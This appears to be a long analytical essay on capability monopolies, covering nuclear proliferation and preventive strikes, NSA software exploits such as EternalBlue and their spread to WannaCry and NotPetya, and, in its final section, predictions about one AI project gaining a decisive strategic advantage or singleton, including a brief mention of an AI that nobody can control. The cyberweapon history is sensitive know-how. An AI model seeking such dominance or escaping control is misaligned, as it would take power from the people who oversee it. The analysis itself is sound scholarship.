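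Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that the armed forces who handle nuclear weapons do not always act as a careful government would want. Officers tend to see war as likely in the long run, which makes them more willing to start one early, and some new nuclear states have weak civilian control of the military. Military routines can also leave weapons exposed or cause accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an American base in Minnesota shot at an apparent intruder on the fence, probably a bear. The alarm he raised malfunctioned at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun.

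Waltz found preventive strikes on states that have, or may have, nuclear weapons "hard to imagine", but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* collects cases in which governments seriously considered them. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union contemplated striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. Iraq did attack a nuclear-armed state's main reactor site when it fired missiles at Dimona in Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, but they came nowhere near it. The record supports Waltz more than Sagan unless near misses count as well as what governments did.

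The end of the Cold War started a similar argument about power in general. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that other states could not hope to match it and would not try. The rivalry between great powers that had caused the worst wars would therefore disappear. His argument depends on the lead being very large, because a narrow one invites a challenge.

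Nuno Monteiro, who also co-wrote *Known Unknowns*, disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He accepted that great powers had stopped fighting each other but pointed to the wars that a dominant power fights with weak states. A weak state that defies the dominant power has no great-power protector, so it fears attack and has a strong reason to want nuclear weapons. That gives the dominant power a reason to attack it. By Monteiro's count, the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. His book *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) develops the argument and holds that American dominance could last a long time and still produce frequent wars.

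Monteiro's figures count years at war, which gives the bombing of Serbia in 1999 the same weight as a year of the Second World War, so they do not refute Wohlforth on the wars that kill the most people. Both may be right, because a very large lead can discourage the strongest competitors and also frighten the weaker states that the leader already regards as enemies.

### China's bomb

China confronted the United States several times before it had nuclear weapons. It fought American troops in Korea from 1950 and shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally, in 1954 and 1958. American officials hinted more than once that they might use the bomb. In January 1955, during the first Taiwan crisis, China's leader, Mao Zedong, decided to build one. He said the next year that a country needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied.

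By the early 1960s US officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. President John F. Kennedy was especially worried, and Fuhrmann finds that Kennedy seriously considered using force. The options included attacking China's nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about action against China, but Khrushchev was not interested.

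In September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, and his advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to attack without provocation. State Department planners had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance in Asia much, because the risk of its own destruction would force China to be careful. In Powell's terms, officials judged the cost of war to be high and the expected shift in power to be small.

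China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The government declared the same day that it aimed to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it promised never to use the bomb first. Four countries, two of them bitter enemies, already had the bomb, so "monopoly" here meant possession by a small, exclusive group rather than by one country. The statement was also propaganda, and Mao wanted prestige as well as protection. Still, the timing of Mao's decision to build the bomb supports the view that nuclear threats from a much stronger country speed up a weaker country's efforts to develop its own weapons.

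The American fears turned out to be exaggerated. Kennedy had expected China's ideological fervour to make it more aggressive once it had the bomb, but an American president visited Beijing within eight years of the test. China's relations with the Soviet Union went less well. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, which counts against the view that nuclear weapons make both sides careful. The clash led to the Soviet discussion of a strike on China's nuclear sites, and by then China had bombs it might have used to retaliate.

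### Israel's monopoly in the Middle East

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it probably had its first usable ones by 1967. No other country in the Middle East has built any. This monopoly has lasted more than half a century, far longer than the American one, in a region with frequent wars.

Israel's nuclear monopoly did not prevent the largest war that followed. Egypt had planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, within range of its air-defence missiles, and could not have expected to conquer Israel.

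In *Tempting Fate*, Avey explains why states without nuclear weapons sometimes fight states that have them. A nuclear attack would bring the attacker condemnation and perhaps retaliation by the victim's allies, and a government will accept those consequences only if the danger it faces is very great. A weak opponent fighting for a limited goal may not pose such a danger, so it has some room to fight. Egypt could therefore attack in Sinai without much fear of a nuclear strike on Cairo, as long as the fighting stayed in the peninsula.

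Avey uses four case studies of how leaders thought about an opponent's nuclear weapons: Egypt against Israel in 1969–70 and 1973, Iraq under Saddam Hussein against the United States, China against the United States in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union against the United States from 1946 to the Berlin blockade. Only the Soviet case did not escalate to war. The method is good for finding out why leaders risked confrontation, but four prominent confrontations cannot show how often a nuclear monopoly deterred others from starting one.

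In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), Waltz argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly was the main cause of instability in the Middle East. He thought that other states would always try to balance unchecked power, and was surprised only that it had taken so long in this case. Israel had bombed Iraqi and Syrian reactors to remain the region's only nuclear power. Waltz argued that such strikes could delay a balance but also made Israel's enemies keener to restore it. He expected an Iranian bomb to make both sides cautious, as he believed nuclear weapons had done for other rivals.

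The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, published Fuhrmann's study as a reply. Its introduction criticises Waltz for ignoring how provocative it is to seek the bomb, and counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes in about three decades. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objected on different grounds, arguing that a state may feel safer with its own nuclear weapons and take more risks short of all-out war, as Pakistan did when it sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons.

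The point about provocation is largely compatible with Waltz's argument. He was describing a Middle East in which two states already had the bomb, and the strikes happened before a second state had it. A cross-national analysis described by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project, found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons, especially in disputes over territory. Once it has them, the risk falls sharply, though not below that of states that never tried. This is roughly what Powell's theory predicts, and it means that even someone who accepts Waltz's view of a region with two nuclear states has to worry about the period before the second one gets the bomb.

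Israel's nuclear monopoly has probably still improved its security somewhat. No group of Arab states has launched a war on the same scale since 1973, and Egypt made peace in 1979. But Israel also has American support and the strongest conventional forces in the region, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are rarer than the theory might suggest. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. It tests statistically what distinguished the pairs of countries in these cases from other pairs.

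A history of violent conflict between the two states made an attack more likely. The coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers got the same result when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, although this cannot correct a mistake in the choice of cases. Authoritarian governments were also more likely to be attacked. Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building the bomb as democracies, and no country bombed their nuclear facilities.

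Fuhrmann and Kreps found no statistical support for the common belief that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought a particular enemy might use the bomb. Several individual cases suggest that such fears can deter an attack. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials were worried about condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, judged the likely military losses too high and made a deal instead. The statistical result may mean only that governments weigh the consequences late, after fear of an enemy has already led them to consider an attack.

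An attacker also has to know where the important facilities are and be able to destroy them. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one essential site when they were attacked. Most other attacks happened during wars that had started for different reasons, beginning with a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear project. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some Iraqi facilities because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

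### Osirak and al-Kibar

Osirak, near Baghdad, was a French-built research reactor under international safeguards. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Many American officials came to agree that the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier in that war.

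Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, and reaches a different conclusion. Before the raid, Iraq's interest in a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized", according to the study as quoted by USC Dornsife. Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn how to run a better reactor later, not to make plutonium for weapons. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. In a New Statesman passage, Braut-Hegghammer dates the programme to September 1981, three months after the raid, and describes a separate organisation with its own staff and ample money.

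RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter, according to which Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

The raid did make it harder for Iraq to build a bomb. France refused to go on helping, and Iraq had to turn to a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was also very inefficient, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. Nobody can know whether Saddam, who was at war with Iran for most of those years, would have started a serious programme without the Israeli attack. His invasion of Kuwait finally stopped him, because it led to a much bigger war and years of inspections. Israel had gained time but had not planned for what would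 happen when that time ran out.

The attack on Syria went better for Israel. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush considered the raid militarily easy but refused because he expected a severe backlash to bombing a country without warning or public justification. The backlash was slight, and few governments condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins before inspectors could see them. It is not known to have built another reactor, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

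*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why the results differ. A country with hardly any nuclear industry may give up after an attack, because starting again is expensive and suppliers stay away. One that is partway to making its own bomb material might give up or press on. A country that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent, so an attack may speed up its program. The brief calls this a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a much stronger claim. It gave Iran as its example of a country in the most dangerous position.

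### Iran since June 2025

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, whereas the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941 had followed several wars between attacker and target. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones and had enough trained people to rebuild.

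Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Fuhrmann and Kreps had been sceptical because Iran and Israel had not fought each other directly, but the two countries had since exchanged missile and air strikes in April and October 2024. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it knew that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need.

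This was close to the situation that Debs and Monteiro describe, except that inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared sites. The attackers therefore had to guess at Iran's intentions and at anything it had not declared, but not at the size of its known stockpile. Lilienthal's panel had warned in 1946 that inspectors would face the problem of judging intentions.

The bombing made Iran's nuclear programme much harder to assess. When it began, Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA has not been able to check what happened to it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November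 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" that month, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence how long the campaign delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel did not treat the matter as settled, and on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended, they began a larger war against Iran. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the war's main objectives, and that the attackers hit several key nuclear sites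 again. In October 2026, with the war in its eighth month, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding that Iran make a "meaningful" cut in its capacity to enrich uranium.

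## State hacking tools and how others acquired them

A computer program called Stuxnet damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz fifteen years before the United States and Israel bombed the country's enrichment plants. The United States and Israel almost certainly wrote it, though neither has admitted this. Stuxnet exploited flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not fixed. American and Israeli offices also ran Windows, so they were exposed to the same flaws.

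Unlike the American atomic monopoly, which rested on uranium and factories, a monopoly on a software flaw lasts only until someone else finds the flaw in their own copy of the software. Intelligence agencies have held many such monopolies, and a few have ended with enough public detail to show how rivals acquire a hacking capability and what they do with it.

### "Nobody but us"

In the Second World War the Allies broke Germany's Enigma cipher machine while protecting the American machine SIGABA. The two jobs did not conflict, because each side had its own machine. Buchanan's 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* contrasts this with the present, when governments everywhere run the same operating systems and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. An agency that leaves a hole in Windows open to spy on a foreign army also leaves its own defence ministry exposed.

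The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, tried to avoid this problem with a principle it called "nobody but us". The United States would help fix every weakness in a system except those so hard to exploit that only it could use them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. He thought the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get such a weakness fixed.

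Hayden may have been thinking of a weakness in Diffie-Hellman, a method many systems use to agree on a secret key. The method needs a very large prime number, and many systems use the same few primes. By one estimate that Buchanan cites, a supercomputer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one of these primes a year. Cracking the first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that companies use over the internet. Cracking another would open about a fifth of encrypted web traffic. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA ever did this, but its budget of more than $10 billion was large enough to pay for such a machine. A poorer intelligence service could have known about the weakness but been unable to afford to exploit it.

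Other capabilities depended only on keeping a secret. The NSA became the sole editor of a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption needs, and put a back door in it. It also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in its products. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used the generator too. If the usual account is right, another country discovered the back door in Juniper's products and altered it for its own use. Jake Williams, a former NSA operator, concluded that the "nobody but us" argument was finished.

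The doctrine weakened partly because rivals improved, but other changes contributed too. Messaging companies began to encrypt everything by default, so tapped cables and legal demands yielded less information. Police forces also wanted to hack suspects, and trials exposed their methods to defence lawyers. The FBI dropped some prosecutions to avoid this exposure. A capability could therefore lose much of its value to the NSA even if no other country matched it.

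### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

When the US government finds or buys a zero-day, it can keep the flaw secret for spying and attacks or report it to the software's maker. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which existed on paper by 2010. The White House revived the process in 2014, after an outside review prompted by Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. The government published the rules in November 2017.

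Under those rules, an agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies tries to agree on what to do and votes if it can't. The members consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it would be to American spies. They also consider how American companies and alliances would fare if the secret came out. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board because a foreign partner or a commercial seller supplied them on condition of secrecy.

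In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure offers limited reassurance, because the agency did not say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them, and the percentage counts trivial and devastating flaws equally. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee a repair. Michael Sulmeyer, the former Pentagon official on ChinaTalk, supports the process but was disappointed when companies were in no hurry to act on the government's warnings.

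The board's hardest job is to guess whether anyone else will find the flaw. For years it had almost no data to go on.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection.

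If an agency knew of 100 secret software flaws and others found 5.7 per cent of the remaining ones each year, about 75 (100 × 0.943⁵) would still be secret after five years. At 50 per cent a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 3 (100 × 0.5⁵) would remain secret.

Even 75 may be too high. If flaws come to light at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, only about 48 of 100 will remain secret after five years. A few years with unusually high rates may explain part of the difference, because the 5.7 per cent figure is a median and the annual figures varied widely (their standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points).

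Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found higher rates in a study published the same year. They examined more than 4,000 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had a second discoverer within a year. That would leave an agency with 33 to 44 of its 100 flaws after five years. They studied flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often for a reward, while Ablon and Bogart compared a private stockpile with public disclosures. People who hunt for rewards may run similar automated tools on the same popular programs and so find the same flaws.

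The overlap also depends on the period measured, as Herr and Ablon (2017) told a security conference in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the private stockpile, it was under 1 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full fourteen years.

People in the exploit trade doubted the long lifetimes. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, who put the average lifetime closer to one year and the maximum at three. The two accounts may be compatible, since the exploits in the stockpile from outside sellers lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them.

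None of these studies measures how often a rival service secretly finds the same flaw, which is what a sole holder most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about a hostile service that finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Two services could use the same flaw for years, each believing that it alone had it. Ablon and Bogart also found no feature of a flaw that predicted a long life, although they had few cases to test. Hayden's test makes sense for a weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit, but the NSA was mostly guessing when it applied the test to an ordinary mistake in Windows.

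Owning a flaw is also different from owning a capability. Ablon and Bogart suggest that different searchers may seldom find the same flaw because software has so many. If so, a country can keep all its flaws secret and rivals can still break into the same computers through other flaws. All these figures predate the use of AI models to search for flaws at scale.

### Stuxnet and Iran's answer

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about a thousand of them. Buchanan counts at least five zero-days in Stuxnet, more than anyone had seen in a single operation. But at least one was hardly exclusive, because a security magazine had described it in 2009 and Microsoft had not acted. Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. Criminals kept using another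 of the flaws it exploited against people who had not installed the patch, and did so for years.

Iran's own hacking was modest at the time. In December 2009, after a disputed election and months of protest, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had briefly redirected visitors from Twitter to a page of its own. In March 2012 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, set up a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to direct national policy. A month later a program erased data on computers at Iran's oil ministry, and officials disconnected the country's main oil export terminal from the internet as a precaution.

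On 15 August 2012, a program called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and left part of a picture of a burning American flag. It did not reach the systems that control oil production, so production continued. In September, hackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic so that customers could not use them, and the attacks continued on and off until the following spring. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 companies, mostly banks, that cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

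In an NSA memo from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later, analysts linked these events. They noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack before Aramco did, and that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". They also believed that the attacks on the banks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. This is good evidence, since the analysts were writing in secret and had no obvious reason to blame their own side.

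Stuxnet probably made Iran build faster and gave it a reason to aim at the United States, but Iran would very likely have built some kind of hacking force anyway. The government already wanted to watch and disrupt its opponents at home, and it had friendly hackers before Stuxnet became public. In 2012 it was also under new sanctions on its oil and banks, which would explain why it targeted an oil company and banks. And the NSA thought Iran had learned from a different attack, the one on its oil ministry. It is similarly unclear whether the bombing of Osirak caused Iraq to expand its weapons programme.

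Iran used simpler attacks that still did harm, against an American ally and private companies that had nothing to do with Natanz. Shamoon was fairly crude and contained programming mistakes, and flooding a website with traffic requires no secret software flaw. Iran did not build another Stuxnet, so if the capability threshold is the covert sabotage of industrial machinery, Stuxnet's makers kept their lead over Iran.

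### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network. A hacker who controlled one machine could use it to quickly take over the others, and one NSA employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite". According to Buchanan, the agency reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft. Another employee admitted that the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the exploit got out.

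In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which some people assume was Russian, began publishing stolen NSA material. Someone, probably the NSA, then warned Microsoft about the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue a month later.

North Korean hackers built it into WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment to release them. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May and infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. A British researcher stopped the outbreak by registering a web address he found in the code. The attackers collected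 only about $140,000 in ransom.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it destroyed data while disguised as ransomware. It combined EternalBlue with another leaked NSA exploit and a tool for stealing passwords, so it could spread from a single unpatched machine to patched ones on the same network. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and NotPetya also reached Russian companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that it was probably still the most expensive destructive cyberattack in history, at more than $10 billion.

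Defenders had 59 days between the patch and WannaCry, and 105 days before NotPetya. The patch was free and anyone could install it, but a huge number of organisations had not. If a monopoly is to stabilise by giving defenders time, they need more than a patch and a few months. The NSA also used up most of the available time by keeping the flaw secret when Microsoft could have started on a patch five years earlier.

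The leak also weakened another argument for monopoly, that a sole holder can't attack without being identified. An investigator who recognised the NSA's code in May 2017 could not use that to identify who had sent it.

Rivals may not have needed the leak to get the NSA's tools. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of them since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. Symantec's best guess was that the group had copied them from an American attack it had observed. A state that uses such a tool on a capable opponent may therefore be giving that opponent a copy.

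NSA employees called the intelligence they got from EternalBlue "unreal", and Buchanan thinks nobody can judge whether the agency was wrong to keep the tool without knowing what that intelligence was. The harm is easier to see. It fell mostly on people who had no part in the decision, and mainly on rich countries with many computers. North Korea had few computers of its own to protect, so it had much less to fear from a weapon that nobody could control.

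### What a country needs besides the tool

Max Smeets argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that exploits are only one of five things a state needs for military hacking. The others are skilled people, software to use once inside a network, infrastructure (servers to work from and places to test), and an organisation that can coordinate the work. He considers people the most important. Jon Lindsay had reached a similar conclusion in 2013 about Stuxnet, whose makers needed detailed intelligence about Natanz, engineers who understood centrifuges, and equipment to rehearse on. He thought such demands favour strong states over weak ones.

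A stolen exploit does not turn a government into a serious cyber power. Akoto examined state-linked hacking incidents from 2000 to 2020 and found that countries with low or middling capability seldom began sustained campaigns. Highly capable countries were much more likely to begin them, and countries that had started rarely stopped.

Hackers need the most skill to get into one chosen system, do exactly what they intend and leave undetected. A group that doesn't mind whom it hurts can manage with much less. WannaCry made very little money and spread out of its creators' control, but it still closed hospital departments. A sole holder may therefore keep its lead in careful espionage and sabotage for many years while losing its monopoly on causing rapid, widespread damage.

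### Why a secret tool makes a poor threat

Suppose a government can hack the cranes in a rival's largest port and wants to use this ability to deter an invasion. The rival may not believe a hint, but if the government gives proof, the port's engineers will find the flaw and fix it. The government could stop the cranes for an hour as a demonstration, but that would be an attack on the country it was trying to deter, and it probably couldn't use the same flaw again.

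According to internal documents that Buchanan quotes, the NSA warned its own staff that an adversary can avoid using a code once it learns that the agency can break it, even without knowing how. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy at the White House, said of such capabilities: "If you know much about it, cyber is very easy to defend against." On ChinaTalk, Buchanan compared hacking to stealing a card or stacking the deck, which improves your position but is a bad way to persuade your opponent to fold.

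Secrecy makes deterrence harder, but it also keeps rivals from racing to match a tool they don't know exists. They become alarmed when someone discovers the tool, usually after the holder has used it. Discovery can also be dangerous, because a government that finds foreign code in its power grid during a crisis can't easily tell whether the intruder was collecting information or preparing to cut the power.

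So far no such discovery has started a war. Attackers often can't produce the right exploit at the moment they want to retaliate, and an exploit's effects are hard to predict and usually temporary. Governments have also been reluctant to answer a hacking attack with military force.

### Dominance, constant contact and stability

Some theorists of international trade think that an open world economy needs one dominant country, which pays to maintain the system because it gains the most from it. In 2017 Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore asked whether the internet needs such a country too. The idea has some merit, because the United States depends on the internet more than most of its rivals do and so has good reason to want flaws fixed, and its agencies report many of them. But the same government also weakened an encryption standard and kept EternalBlue secret. Companies and countries did not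 abandon the internet when they found out, perhaps only because it was too useful to give up.

Other theorists favour constant activity. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, adopted a strategy called persistent engagement, in which it continually disrupts opponents on their own networks. Many people feared that this would lead to escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, responded with the idea of "agreed competition", in which rival states try to gain what they can without a war and learn the limits by testing them and seeing how the other responds. In this theory, a country that holds back can lose a good deal to hacking that never amounts to an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*,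 agreed with Smeets that such campaigns had become an American concern.

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that any of this leads to stability. A stable system needs something that pushes it back towards balance, as a thermostat does, and they see nothing like that in cyberspace. In a computer tournament held by Robert Axelrod in 1980, the winning strategy was to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. That works when both players agree on what counts as cheating, but the American and Russian governments each thought the other had cheated first. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and for the exposure of Russian doping at the Olympics.

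Healey and Snyder also find no obvious fall in attacks on the United States after eight years of the strategy. This is a fair test of what Cyber Command promised, but not a conclusive one, because the attacks might have been worse without the strategy. Their best example of a decline is Chinese theft of business secrets, which dropped sharply after the Obama administration began making it a central issue in relations with Beijing in 2013. China was also reorganising its armed forces in those years, so American pressure may not fully explain the drop.

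Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett replied in October in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026). They welcomed criticism of the theory and pointed out that it is now part of many countries' national cyber strategies. That makes the dispute more important but does little to settle it, since many governments can adopt the same mistaken idea.

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that hacking can release pressure in calm periods, because it lets a government hit back without shooting, but that the same operation can start a fight in a tense period. The absence of a cyber war over three decades may therefore reflect relations between the great powers in those decades more than the nature of hacking.

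Healey and Snyder distinguish between two kinds of restrained rivalry. In one, nobody expects to dominate and each side takes what it can get. In the other, each side holds back for now while trying to win permanent control, and the prospect of losing makes both take greater risks. A country trying to preserve a monopoly has already chosen the second, more dangerous kind, even if it never attacks.

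## What was predicted about a single AI leader

From 2014 to early 2026, before Mythos Preview, people who expected very powerful AI argued about what would happen if one company or country got far ahead. They had no real case to examine, so they reasoned from game theory and the history of nuclear weapons. Most of them had superintelligence in mind, which would be far more capable than a hacking model, so only some of their predictions apply to hacking.

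### The case for getting ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). He called the possible result a singleton, a world with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

Whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a lasting lead depends on how closely the second one follows and how fast AI improves. Suppose the second project is six months behind. If AI takes ten years to go from human ability to far beyond it, the two projects stay close throughout. If it takes two months, the first project finishes four months before the second one starts. Progress that fast would probably require AI systems to do the AI research, with each generation building a better one. This is called recursion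 or an intelligence explosion, and nearly every argument for a lasting lead relies on it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this kind of analysis into advice for the American government in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of only months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, but he wanted a longer one for safety. A government that is two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its AI does what it is told, but one that is two months ahead would lose first place by doing so. Once an American victory was clear, he wanted Washington to offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for limits on the spread of the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope of avoiding "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

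This plan works only if the leader knows roughly how long its lead is and uses some of it to work on safety. The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging precedent on both points. The CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was wrong by years, and the United States used the time to build more bombs. The timing of the offer is also a problem, because China would receive it when it knew it was about to lose but could perhaps still do some damage, which is when a state has the most reason to attack.

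Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted an alliance of democracies to lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, deny rivals access to them and use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits with countries that supported the alliance. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2025, he wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI.

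Amodei's argument therefore also relies on AI speeding up AI research. It requires the alliance to hold together, export controls to work, and the members to remain democracies once they have such power. Amadori and colleagues note that writers of this school seldom predict confidently that the democracies will win, but argue that they have to try because losing would be so much worse.

*Against racing to AGI* presents that reasoning as a game between two countries. If neither races, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would score higher if neither raced than if both did.

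These scores leave out the dangers of the race itself, such as a war or an AI that nobody can control. Suppose, for illustration, that any race takes 2 points from each country. Racing alone now scores 2, which is less than the 3 for mutual patience. Racing against a racer scores 0, which is still better than the −2 for standing by. Each country should now race only if it expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* similarly accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but it finds such certainty implausible and argues that a country can influence what its rival does.

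### Deterrence by sabotage

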